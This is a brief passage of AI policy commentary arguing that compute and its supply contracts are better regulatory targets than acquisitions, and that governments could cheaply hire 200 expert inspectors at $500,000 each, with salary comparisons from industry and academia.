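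Rules on acquisitions would probably have made more difference in 2013, when skill was scarcer than compute. Compute and the contracts that supply it are now more promising targets for regulation.

A shortage of inspectors is much cheaper to fix. A government could hire 200 experts at $500,000 each for $100 million a year, about what Anthropic earned every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Akcigit and colleagues put top earnings at $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, so that salary would not attract everyone, but it is well above top academic pay.
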